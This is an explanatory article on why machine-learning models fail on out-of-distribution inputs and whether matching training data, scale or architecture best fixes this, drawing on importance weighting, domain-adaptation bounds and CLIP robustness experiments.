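# Matching training data to deployment inputs, compared with scale and architecture, as a remedy for out-of-distribution failure

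## What out-of-distribution failure is and the three proposed remedies

A machine-learning model's accuracy usually falls when its inputs are unlike the examples it was trained on. For example, in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on 10,000 daytime photographs of ten kinds of common object. The network correctly named the object in 80.4% of new daytime photographs, but in 48.3% of night photographs of the same ten kinds of object. Random guessing would score 10%.

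The network scored that 48.3% after training on photographs whose brightness, contrast and colour the researchers had randomly varied. Without those variations, it scored 36.0% at night. The researchers also gave the network a new first layer that responds very little to the strength of the light. With both that layer and the colour variations, the night score rose to 59.7%, still with no night photographs in the training set. The altered network scored 81.5% by day, more than 20 points higher than at night.

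Engineers have three broad remedies for a failure like this. They can make the training data resemble the inputs the model will receive in use, make the model and its dataset larger, or change the network's architecture. People disagree, sometimes sharply, about which remedy matters most, partly because they use the terms loosely.

### Distributions and how they shift

A data distribution is a source of examples, described by how probable each example is. For an image classifier, each example pairs an input x (a photograph) with the correct answer y (the name of the object). An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Deployment inputs are those a model receives in actual use, and a test set is only a stand-in for them. "In-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" describe sources more than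 single pictures, because a photograph taken at dusk could have come from either a daytime or a nighttime collection.

Statisticians write the distribution as P(x, y) and classify shifts by which part of it changes between training and deployment. Xu (2025) gives the usual definitions in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*.

- In covariate shift the inputs P(x) change while P(y|x), the correct answer for a given input, stays the same. The pictures get darker, but a bus is still a bus.
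- In label shift the frequencies of the answers P(y) change while P(x|y), the look of each kind of thing, stays the same. The camera moves to a street with many more buses, and they look like the buses in the training set.
- In concept shift P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. After an election, the question of who is president has a new correct answer.

Real failures combine these shifts. A street camera at night records darker pictures and probably fewer pedestrians, which is both covariate shift and label shift. Concept shift poses a different problem for anyone planning to collect data, because it makes the labels on old examples wrong, even when their inputs closely resemble the new ones.

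Shifts also differ in whether the training data contained the new condition at all. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for testing models under realistic shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) treat a distribution as a mixture of domains such as hospitals, cameras or times of day: P = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + …, where q₁ is the share of the data that comes from domain 1. They call the problem domain generalization if the deployment domains had a share of zero in training, as when a hospital buys a tumour detector trained on other hospitals' slides, and subpopulation shift if every deployment domain occurred in training and only the shares differ.

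Test data can differ from training data without lowering a network's accuracy. Koh and colleagues trained a network to report which of nine kinds of road user, vehicle or sign appeared in driving photographs. About half of the training photographs were taken in daytime. The network scored 87.1% on the original mixture and slightly higher, 89.7%, on a test set with no daytime photographs. The task was easy, though. Koh and colleagues note that earlier work found worse results at night when the network had to draw a box around each object. They suggest that tail lights are enough to show that a car is present but not where its edges are.

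### What each remedy changes

Matching means collecting, selecting or reweighting training data so that its inputs resemble the deployment inputs. In the notation above, matching moves the training shares q₁, q₂ and so on towards the shares expected in use. Coverage is a weaker requirement, met when every condition that will occur in use has a training share above zero. The driving photographs covered night conditions but did not match an all-night test set.

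Scale can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the amount of training data, or the computation used for training. These often increase together, but they're different interventions. For example, a larger network trained on the same daytime photographs still has no night photographs to learn from.

Architecture is the structure of the network. It matters for unfamiliar inputs because many solutions fit the same training data equally well, and the structure makes training more likely to reach some than others. Researchers call this preference an inductive bias. The best-known example is convolution. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, so the training set doesn't need to include each object in every position.

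The new first layer in the day-and-night experiment builds in an inductive bias about light. Roughly, it measures how much the intensity changes from one point of the picture to the next and divides that change by the intensity itself. Halving the light halves both numbers, so the ratio stays the same. The layer therefore passes on an outline of the scene that depends much less on brightness. It also throws away useful colour information, as Lengyel and colleagues acknowledge, and it assumes matt surfaces and even lighting, which are simplifications that don't hold in most scenes. An inductive bias like this targets one particular kind of shift, so the ratio doesn't help with a photograph taken from an unfamiliar angle.

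### More data and wider data

"Add more data" can mean adding examples from the conditions already in the dataset, in the same proportions, or adding examples from conditions the dataset lacked. Enlarging a dataset usually does both, and then researchers can't tell from the experiment which one helped.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that in work he published in 1998 he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks could copy some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the training set contained no case in which the last digit should come out as 1, and a million more even numbers would not have added one. Marcus draws a broader conclusion, that such networks interpolate well between their examples and extrapolate badly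 beyond them.

Xu trained the same object detector five times on 40,000 driving images, varying how many were taken at night instead of in daytime. The score on night images, which measures how well the detector finds objects and places boxes on them, was 31.8 out of 100 with no night images in training, 41.9 with 5,000 and 45.5 with 20,000. Most of the gain came from including some night images at all, since the first 5,000 added ten points and the next 15,000 added fewer than four. The small increases between 5,000 and 20,000 (to 43.4, then 44.1) may be noise, because Xu used a single random seed. The training data was never more than half night images, so the experiment doesn't show what fully matching it to an all-night test would achieve.

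The evidence from language models is less clear. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalled in an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*, that GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, learned from about a billion words of mostly literary text and generalized poorly to other kinds of writing. He said generalization began with GPT-2, whose developers collected text from all over the internet, and he credits the breadth of that text. But the dataset and the network also became much larger, so the example supports size as much as coverage.

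Rarity in the training data doesn't predict failure by itself, either. *Day2Dark* (2022), a study of networks that recognise activities in video, found that several types of network were less accurate on dark videos. Very bright videos were also rare in the training data, but accuracy on them did not drop. The study attributes part of the drop on dark videos to their low colour contrast, which changes the features the network computes. Counting the examples of each condition in a dataset is a start, but it doesn't measure how much each condition differs from the rest of the data.

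### The claim, and who holds what

The claim examined here has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that the training distribution determines whether a model is reliable, and size and architecture hardly matter. The weak version is that a mismatch between training data and deployment inputs is usually the first thing to fix, though size and architecture may still matter a good deal afterwards.

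James Betker's *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023) comes closest to the strong form. After nearly a year of training image and text generators at OpenAI, he wrote that different networks trained on the same data for long enough end up behaving alike, and that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". He gives no measurements, and he limits the claim to models with "enough weights and training time", so he still treats sufficient scale as a requirement.

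The day-and-night experiment still poses a problem for the strong form of the claim. Trained on the same 10,000 photographs, the ordinary network and the one with the new first layer were about a point apart by day, much as Betker would expect, but more than 11 points apart at night. Agreement on inputs like the training data is weak evidence of agreement elsewhere, because the data do less to determine which solution is right there. A defender could reply that ResNet-18 is small and 10,000 photographs are few, and that the difference would vanish with a large enough network and enough photographs. That may be true, but it makes scale part of the answer.

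*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), the classic text on scale, argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that he still holds the hypothesis that clever new techniques matter much less than a handful of ingredients, including computation, the quantity of data and a broad distribution of data, which amounts to coverage. According to Patel's paraphrase, Sutton objects to today's language models because a system with the core of human learning would not need such enormous amounts of data and purpose-built training tasks.

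Marcus, Yann LeCun and François Chollet hold that the design has to change. Marcus wants hybrids in which neural networks recognise patterns and rule-based programs plan and reason. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), he cited a block-stacking experiment in which a hybrid solved a version with an extra, previously unseen block 78% of the time, while two neural robot controllers failed. He also called hybrids only a starting point. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, rejects the idea that enlarging language models will by itself lead to human-level AI. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* quotes him describing them as systems with gigantic memory and retrieval that do not invent new solutions.

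Chollet's diagnosis is fairly close to Betker's, but his practical conclusion is the opposite. In a textbook excerpted in Mynavi News' *生成AIはなぜ単純な質問を間違えるのか* (2026), he and Matthew Watson write that a language model's success on a problem depends on the problem's familiarity and not at all on its complexity. Their example comes from ChatGPT's first months, when it answered that 10 kilograms of steel and 1 kilogram of feathers weigh the same, apparently because the trick question with equal weights is all over the internet. They think that if success depends only on familiarity, enlarging the model and its data won't remove this limit, and future systems must combine pattern recognition with program-like reasoning.

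This dispute is partly about human-level AI, a much bigger question than whether a classifier works at night, and partly about terminology. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), Marcus now says that since late 2023 AI companies have been surrounding their models with conventional program code while telling the public that they only make the models bigger. He counts the combination as a hybrid design, but the added code leaves the network's structure unchanged, so it isn't a change of architecture in the sense used here. Evidence that such code helps is therefore not evidence for or against a new kind of network.

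### What a fair comparison holds constant

An experimenter can credit a gain to one remedy only by holding the others constant. A test of architecture needs the same training examples for every network. A test of data needs the same architecture, number of examples and amount of training throughout, as in Xu's five runs. A test of model size or dataset size needs a fixed proportion of each condition in the training data, because otherwise it also tests coverage.

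Training details can matter as much as these main factors. *Similarity Min-Max* (2023) tested the same kind of plain network on the same day-and-night benchmark as Lengyel and colleagues, but reports a night score of 53.3%, compared with their 48.3%. The network with the light-insensitive layer scored 60.3%, about the same as before, so the layer's advantage shrank from 11.4 points to 7.0, presumably because the training recipe or the test pictures differed. The study's own method, which also needed no real night photographs, reached 65.9%. Models that are stronger overall also tend to score higher on every test, familiar or not, so researchers measure effective robustness, which is OOD accuracy above what a model's in-distribution accuracy would predict.

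The measured size of an out-of-distribution failure depends on the baseline. Koh and colleagues describe a model that predicts where a protein called MAX binds to DNA. It scored 68.3 on cell types from its training set and 45.0 on liver cells, which were new to it, an apparent loss of 23 points. But a model trained on liver data scored only 57.6 on liver, partly because those measurements are noisier, so nearly half the loss was not caused by the cell type being new. For another protein, JUND, the same comparison increased the average loss, from 11 points against the familiar cell types to almost 20 against models trained on each test cell type alone. Koh and colleagues suspect that the network was too limited, or its inputs too poor, to fit several cell types at once. If so, a training method designed for robustness to shift would be unlikely to help much.

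## Why matching training inputs to deployment inputs reduces error, and what it requires

A model's error rate is an average over inputs, so it changes when the mix of inputs changes, even if the model's error rate on each kind of input stays the same. Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on 10,000 street photographs, 9,500 taken during the day and 500 at night. The classifier mislabels 4% of new day photographs and 20% of new night photographs. On new photographs in the training proportions, its error rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 4.8%. If half of the photographs in deployment are taken at night, ten times the share in training, its error rate is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20% = 12%.

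### Importance weighting

The mathematical form of matching is importance weighting. Write p_train(x) and p_deploy(x) for the probability of an input x in training and in deployment, and e(x) for the model's expected error on x. The deployment error is the sum of p_deploy(x) × e(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_train(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ p_deploy(x) e(x) = Σ p_train(x) × [p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)] × e(x)

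The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution in which each example counts w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x) times. In the example, a day photograph has a weight of 0.5 / 0.95 ≈ 0.526 and a night photograph has a weight of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. If the engineer tests the classifier on a fresh set of 9,500 day and 500 night photographs, it will make about 380 mistakes on the day photographs and 100 on the night photographs. The unweighted error rate is 480 / 10,000, or 4.8%. Weighting the mistakes gives (380 × 0.526 + 100 × 10) / 10,000, or about 12%, which is the deployment error.

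The same weights can be used in training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, describe two common ways to do this: multiply each example's training loss by its weight, or resample the dataset so that examples with large weights appear more often. For label shift, the weight is instead the answer's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in training.

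The derivation requires that every input that can occur in deployment can also occur in training, and that the correct answer for each input is the same in both. Concept shift violates the second condition because the correct answers change, so giving outdated examples extra weight only reinforces outdated answers.

A collection with no night photographs fails the condition about inputs. The weight of a night photograph would be 0.5 / 0, which is undefined, and reweighting the day photographs cannot make up for the missing ones. The only way to match the deployment inputs is then to add night photographs.

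Weights also make results less precise. In the weighted average, 500 night photographs carry half of the total weight, so a few unusual ones can change the result a lot. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. Σw is 10,000 and Σw² is about 52,600, so the effective sample size is about 1,900. The formula is a rule of thumb because it assumes errors vary as much by day as at night.

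The formula also shows which new photographs are worth collecting. For a half-and-half deployment it reduces to 4DN / (D + N), where D and N are the numbers of day and night photographs. Another 1,000 day photographs would raise the effective sample size from 1,900 to about 1,910, while another 1,000 night photographs would raise it to about 5,200. With 500 night photographs, the effective sample size stays below 2,000 no matter how many day photographs are added.

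The engineer in this example knows the share of night photographs in both the training data and the deployment data. Engineers often don't know the ratio and have to estimate it. One way is to train a second classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs and convert its probabilities into weights. Errors in the estimated weights carry over into the result.

### When a model needs no weights

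Reweighting training examples changes what a model learns only if the model can't fit all of them. Byrd and Lipton mention the example of a straight line fitted to data from a curve. The line can't match the whole curve, so the weights influence where its errors occur.

The straight line that best fits y = x² depends on the range of inputs. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is y = x − 1/6. For inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, it is y = 3x − 13/6. At x = 2, where the correct value is 4, the first line gives 1.83 and the second gives 3.83. A model that can represent squares can fit both ranges exactly, and with enough data it learns y = x² from either one.

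Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed the general case in 2000, and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short derivation. Suppose that one setting of the model's parameters, θ*, reproduces the true probability of every answer to every input, and that error is measured by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. At any single input, another setting θ has a higher average loss than θ* by an amount called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Since θ* is at least as good as any other setting on each input, it minimises average error for any mix of inputs, including those in training and deployment. For linear regression, Tian adds that the error on shifted inputs exceeds the unavoidable noise by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

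This is the formal case for scale as a substitute for matching. A larger network can represent more rules, so the true one is more likely to be among them, and a larger dataset brings training closer to finding it. The day-and-night example also supports scale. If the share of night photographs stays at 5%, a collection of 100,000 includes 5,000 of them, as many as a perfectly matched collection of 10,000. If unmatched photographs cost a tenth as much as matched ones, the engineer may have no reason to match.

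Even with this result, the training inputs must cover the deployment inputs, because θ* may be only one of several settings that are best on the training inputs. Without night photographs, two settings that agree by day and differ at night have the same training error, however many day photographs are added. The curve avoided this problem because a quadratic has only three coefficients, which any three points on the curve determine. A large neural network has no such restriction, so its behaviour outside the training inputs depends on its inductive bias.

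### Why weights fade in large networks

Weights can also lose their effect in a large network that has not found the true rule, if the network can classify every training example correctly and training continues after it does so.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, never reaches zero. Even after every example is on the correct side of the class boundary, training can still reduce the loss by making the network's scores larger. Suppose an example lies at a distance m from the boundary, and training has scaled the scores by a factor s. Its loss is roughly e^(−sm). Giving the example a weight of 10 changes its loss to 10 × e^(−sm), which equals e^(−s(m − 2.3/s)), because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. The weight therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by 2.3/s, which shrinks towards zero as s grows.

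Soudry and colleagues had proved in 2017 that a linear classifier, trained in this way on classes that a straight boundary can separate, approaches the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights or how many copies of each there are. Byrd and Lipton tested whether ordinary nonlinear networks behave similarly.

Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each and class weights that ranged from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear relation to that number. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, while networks with the same weights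 but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the 82%, because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks. Even so, the weights seem to have mattered no more than the random start. They had little lasting effect even though the unregularised networks scored only 80% to 85% on test images. Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

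L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, limits the growth of s and restored part of the importance weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't penalise large parameters and did not restore the effect. However, with L2 regularisation, the strength of the penalty determines how much the importance weights matter, although it is unrelated to the deployment mix. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect of importance weights fades, and that L2 regularisation restores some of it only when the training data is balanced. This limits the usefulness of L2 regularisation here, because imbalance is a common reason for using importance weights.

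Stopping training early also keeps the importance weights influential, but this may not improve accuracy on new inputs because, according to *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), early stopping and strong regularisation also change the gap between the decision boundary and the examples. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) likewise reports that when training length is limited, the benefit of weighting depends on both that gap and how well the weights balance the two distributions.

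This gives the engineer with 500 night photographs a reason to take new ones instead of copying the old ones until night photographs make up half of the dataset, because only new photographs add positions for the boundary to accommodate. The argument applies only to networks that fit every training example. A language model in pretraining can't predict every next word of a varied text, so it has to compromise between examples. This is one reason the selection of pretraining documents can matter even for very large models.

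### A bound with a term for each remedy

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on deployment error that helps to show where each remedy acts. It applies to classifiers that choose between two answers. For any classifier h that a given kind of model can represent:

deployment error of h ≤ training-distribution error of h + ½d + λ + s

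- The training-distribution error is the classifier's error on new inputs from the same source as the training data.
- The divergence d measures how differently the model class can treat the two sets of inputs. Take any two classifiers from the class and compare how often they disagree on training inputs with how often they disagree on deployment inputs. The largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs, is ½d.
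- λ is the lowest total error, training plus deployment, that any single classifier in the class can achieve. It is large if no classifier in the class does well in both places.
- The sampling term s allows for estimating d from a finite number of unlabelled inputs. It equals 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m), where m is the number of inputs from each source, v is the VC dimension (a measure of how flexible the model class is), and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails.

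The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. In deployment, h's error is at most h*'s error plus the rate at which the two disagree. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their disagreement rate on training inputs. They can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate on training inputs is at most the sum of their errors there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, apart from the sampling term.

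| Term | What can lower it | What does not lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Training-distribution error | More data, a larger network or a better-suited architecture | Unlabelled deployment inputs alone |
| ½d | Matching, or an architecture less sensitive to irrelevant differences such as brightness | A larger network of the same kind |
| λ | A network able to fit both distributions | More examples for the same network |
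| s | More unlabelled inputs from both sources | A more flexible network |

If a larger network can represent everything the smaller one could and more, λ will fall or stay the same, because the best joint classifier is chosen from more candidates. But there are also more pairs of classifiers that might disagree, so d will rise or stay the same. The bound therefore doesn't determine in general whether a larger model will do better in deployment.

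λ can be large for two different reasons. The network may be too limited to fit both distributions, as Koh and colleagues suspected for the protein JUND, and then a more capable network helps. Or the correct answers may conflict, as in concept shift, and then no classifier can be right in both places with the same input. New labels are necessary in that case, together with either the removal of the outdated ones or some extra input, such as a date, that tells the two situations apart.

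An engineer can estimate a closely related divergence without any labels. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two sources of inputs apart and compute 2 × (1 − the sum of its error rates on the two sources). The divergence ranges from 0, when the best classifier does no better than guessing and its error rates add to 1, to 2, when it separates the sources perfectly. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most model classes, so they use an approximation.

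The bound helps explain the causes of error but predicts error rates poorly. In the day-and-night example, the two sets differ by 45 percentage points in their share of night photographs. If the model class includes two classifiers that disagree on every night photograph and on no day photograph, ½d is 0.45 and the bound is at least 4.8% + 45% = 49.8%, compared with an actual error of 12%. Removing all the night photographs from training would raise ½d only from 0.45 to 0.50, yet in Xu's driving experiment, going from no night images to some produced most of the gain. The sampling term can be even less informative. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and 10,000 unlabelled photographs from each source, it is about 5.6, although no error rate can exceed 1.

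Ben-David and colleagues also consider what to do with a few labelled deployment examples. Suppose a company has trained a spam filter on many users' mail, and a new user marks a handful of messages as spam. The company can retrain the filter to minimise α × (error on the new user's messages) + (1 − α) × (error on everyone else's). If α = 1, the filter learns only from the new user's messages, which match the deployment inputs but are few. A smaller α lets it learn from more messages, but the quantity it minimises can then differ from the new user's error by up to (1 − α)(½d + λ). In experiments on classifying the sentiment of texts, intermediate values of α gave better results than training on only the old data, only the new data, or all examples weighted equally.

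### Task shift in in-context learning

Language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Recent theory addresses how this ability, called in-context learning, depends on the tasks in the pretraining data. The distribution shift in this case is the difference between those tasks and the ones users bring.

Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, bound the error on shifted tasks by the error on pretraining tasks multiplied by the worst-case density ratio, the largest value of p_deploy / p_train over all tasks. This is importance weighting with every weight replaced by the largest one. For the photographs, the bound is 10 × 4.8% = 48%, again far above 12%. Unlike Ben-David and colleagues' divergence, the ratio becomes infinite when a deployment condition is missing from training,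 so it reflects a loss of coverage.

A second result in their paper suggests that it is much less serious for a task to be rare in pretraining than to be absent from it. The result concerns an ideal learner that has fit the pretraining distribution perfectly and must infer the task from the prompt. The main term in its error is proportional to log(1/π) / T, where π is the task's density in pretraining and T is the number of examples in the prompt. Making a task 1,000 times rarer adds only about 6.9 to the logarithm, and more examples in the prompt can make up for that. But if the task had zero density in pretraining, the error no longer falls to zero as examples accumulate.

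Including more unusual tasks in training can, however, increase error on typical ones. Azizian and Hasan trained small transformers to infer linear rules from up to 64 examples, drawing the pretraining tasks either from a normal distribution or from heavy-tailed ones, which contain more extreme tasks. With unlimited pretraining tasks, the heavy-tailed distributions gave lower error on tasks far from the centre, and the normal distribution did better close to it. With few pretraining tasks, the heavy-tailed distributions lost their advantage even on distant tasks. Reweighting the tasks to imitate a uniform distribution brought small improvements under large shifts in some settings and practically none in others.

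Matching pretraining tasks perfectly to test tasks is not always the best choice. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, also studied linear rules. Each task is a list of coefficients, and the tasks vary much more in some directions than in others. For a simplified transformer, they derived an error formula with a term for misalignment, which is large when the test tasks vary most in directions where the pretraining tasks varied least. The same term predicted almost perfectly which test distributions would produce higher error in an ordinary two-layer transformer, with a rank correlation of 0.99, though a much simpler measure reached 0.96.

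They then fixed the test tasks and used the formula to compare pretraining distributions. When the pretraining data contained few distinct tasks, concentrating them more heavily on the strongest directions gave lower error than copying the test distribution. With so little data, the model does better by learning the main directions well than by learning all of them weakly. Too much concentration raised the error again, because some directions that mattered in the test then rarely appeared in pretraining. The advantage of a mismatch shrank as the number of distinct tasks grew. The comparison rests on a formula for a simplified network and artificial tasks, so a developer can't use it to decide how to mix a language model's pretraining data. But it is a counterexample to the rule that the best training distribution is always the deployment distribution.

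## Experiments that change data, architecture and model size one at a time

Experiments are needed to measure how much each remedy helps, even when theory shows where it acts. Researchers test many models to learn how much out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy usually rises with in-distribution accuracy. They then look for changes that raise OOD accuracy by more than the usual amount for the same gain in in-distribution accuracy. This extra improvement is called effective robustness.

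### Effective robustness

Much of this work starts from ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers later built test sets that use some or all of the same categories but different pictures. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by following the original procedure. ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles against random backgrounds. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains art, patterns and other renditions.

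For each of these test sets, researchers plot each model as a point, with its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test photographs on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the shifted set on the vertical axis. The points usually lie close to a curve, which becomes a straight line when each accuracy a is converted to log(a / (1 − a)), the logarithm of the odds (right answers per wrong answer).

Suppose that on some shifted test set the line corresponds to a halving of the odds. A model with 80% accuracy on ordinary photographs gives four right answers per wrong one, so the line predicts two right answers per wrong one on the shifted set, or 66.7%. A model with 90% accuracy gives nine, so the line predicts 4.5, or 81.8%. Effective robustness is the difference between the accuracy a model achieves and the accuracy the line predicts for it:

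effective robustness of f = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

Here acc_in and acc_out are the in-distribution and OOD accuracies, and β is the fitted line. If a new model scores 80% on ordinary photographs and 75% on the shifted set, and the line predicts 66.7% on the shifted set, its effective robustness is 75 − 66.7 = 8.3 points. A larger model that scores 90% and 81.8% is on the line, so its effective robustness is zero, although it makes fewer mistakes on the shifted set than the new model. Its accuracy also drops by only 8.2 points under the shift, compared with 13.3 for an 80% model on the line. Neither higher accuracy on the shifted set nor a smaller drop is therefore evidence of effective robustness.

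Taori and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), after testing 204 ImageNet models with a wide range of architectures and training methods. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues reported in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) that only a handful of the 204 were off the line. The main exceptions with high accuracy had all been pretrained on larger and more varied datasets, including one of a billion Instagram pictures, but many other models with extra pretraining data stayed on the line. Miller and colleagues proposed in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that the linear relation might hold quite generally. The Taori and Miller groups also trained models on random subsets of the training data. Smaller subsets lowered accuracy, but the models stayed on the same line.

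The line may arise because the models make similar mistakes. Andreassen and colleagues describe earlier theory showing that if models tend to give the same labels to the same pictures, their accuracies on two test sets must lie close to a line, unless the shift is very large. Other researchers had found that ImageNet models agree with each other much more often than expected by chance. If this explanation is right, the line reflects the networks and training methods used so far, and a network that makes different mistakes could fall off it.

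### What made CLIP robust

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was well above the line on several test sets. It learned from 400 million captioned pictures. A contrastive loss trains its image and text networks to give each picture a numerical representation close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the closest. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP lost about 6.

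CLIP differed from earlier models in many ways, several of which could have explained its robustness. OpenAI's researchers had already found that architecture and model size did not affect that robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five other possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*: the number of training images, the distribution they came from, the use of captions in training, the use of phrases at test time, and the contrastive loss. For the number of images, they relied on the earlier experiments with random subsets.

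"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested the effect of captions using 463,622 ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. It compared networks trained on the photographs and this text, as in CLIP, with networks that had the same image encoder but were trained on category labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, both kinds of network had roughly the same accuracy on shifted test sets, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained network from OpenAI's text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness, meaning its accuracy on shifted test sets beyond what its ImageNet accuracy would predict.

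The researchers then tried more than a hundred combinations of phrases on a trained CLIP model, including random words around the category name. Some combinations increased effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses has the same effect, since random guesses are equally inaccurate on every test set. The contrastive loss did not explain CLIP's robustness either, because models trained on ImageNet pictures with several other contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness.

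Changing the training pictures did improve robustness. Fang and colleagues found that a CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, is above the ImageNet line. They trained another network on the same photographs without the captions, by training it to recognise altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category, using that name as the label. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar. Captions had made it easy to assemble a varied training set, but the network didn't need to learn from language to benefit from the pictures.

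Andreassen and colleagues had found something similar with an image classifier trained without captions on Google's internal JFT dataset. They matched its categories to ImageNet's and tested it without training it on ImageNet. It was about five points less accurate than CLIP on ImageNet but had the same effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to a more diverse training distribution. Their experiments give better evidence that the training distribution matters than that its diversity does, because ImageNet and YFCC differ in many ways and the researchers didn't vary diversity separately. The models in the caption experiment were also weak. The best one trained on the full captions reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the conclusion about stronger models depends on the linear trend continuing at higher accuracy.

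### Removing similar pictures and removing a whole style

A large web dataset might help simply because it contains pictures much like those in the tests. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They used LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images, which they reduced to about 200 million by removing duplicates and near-duplicates. They found close copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch test images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised up to 69% of the sketches with copies in the dataset but only 35% of those with no similar counterpart.

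To remove this advantage, the researchers first added the ImageNet training set to LAION. Then, for each test image, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training image was. This left both datasets with the same closest image to each test image.

For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the dataset. After retraining, CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The retrained model scored 68.3% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Based on the trend among models trained on ImageNet, a model with that score would be expected to reach about 14% on sketches, so CLIP kept an advantage of about 30 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues attributed this advantage to the scale and diversity of the dataset.

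But the pruning left many sketches in the training set. If the test set contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure deleted very similar dog sketches but kept sketches of other animals and objects. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues set out to remove the entire style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to whether the picture kept its fine texture. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the remaining images. An image was accepted as natural or as a rendition only at a confidence level where 98% of such decisions were correct on validation images.

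Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images and still made up at least 6.4% of the 2023 dataset pruned against all six test sets. The researchers then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images alone, and on datasets of the same size that included renditions. They also removed pictures of the wrong style from the test sets.

| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
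|---|---:|---:|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural images in the training set with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a percentage point. The network, the training procedure and the number of images stayed the same, so the gain came from the content of the data.

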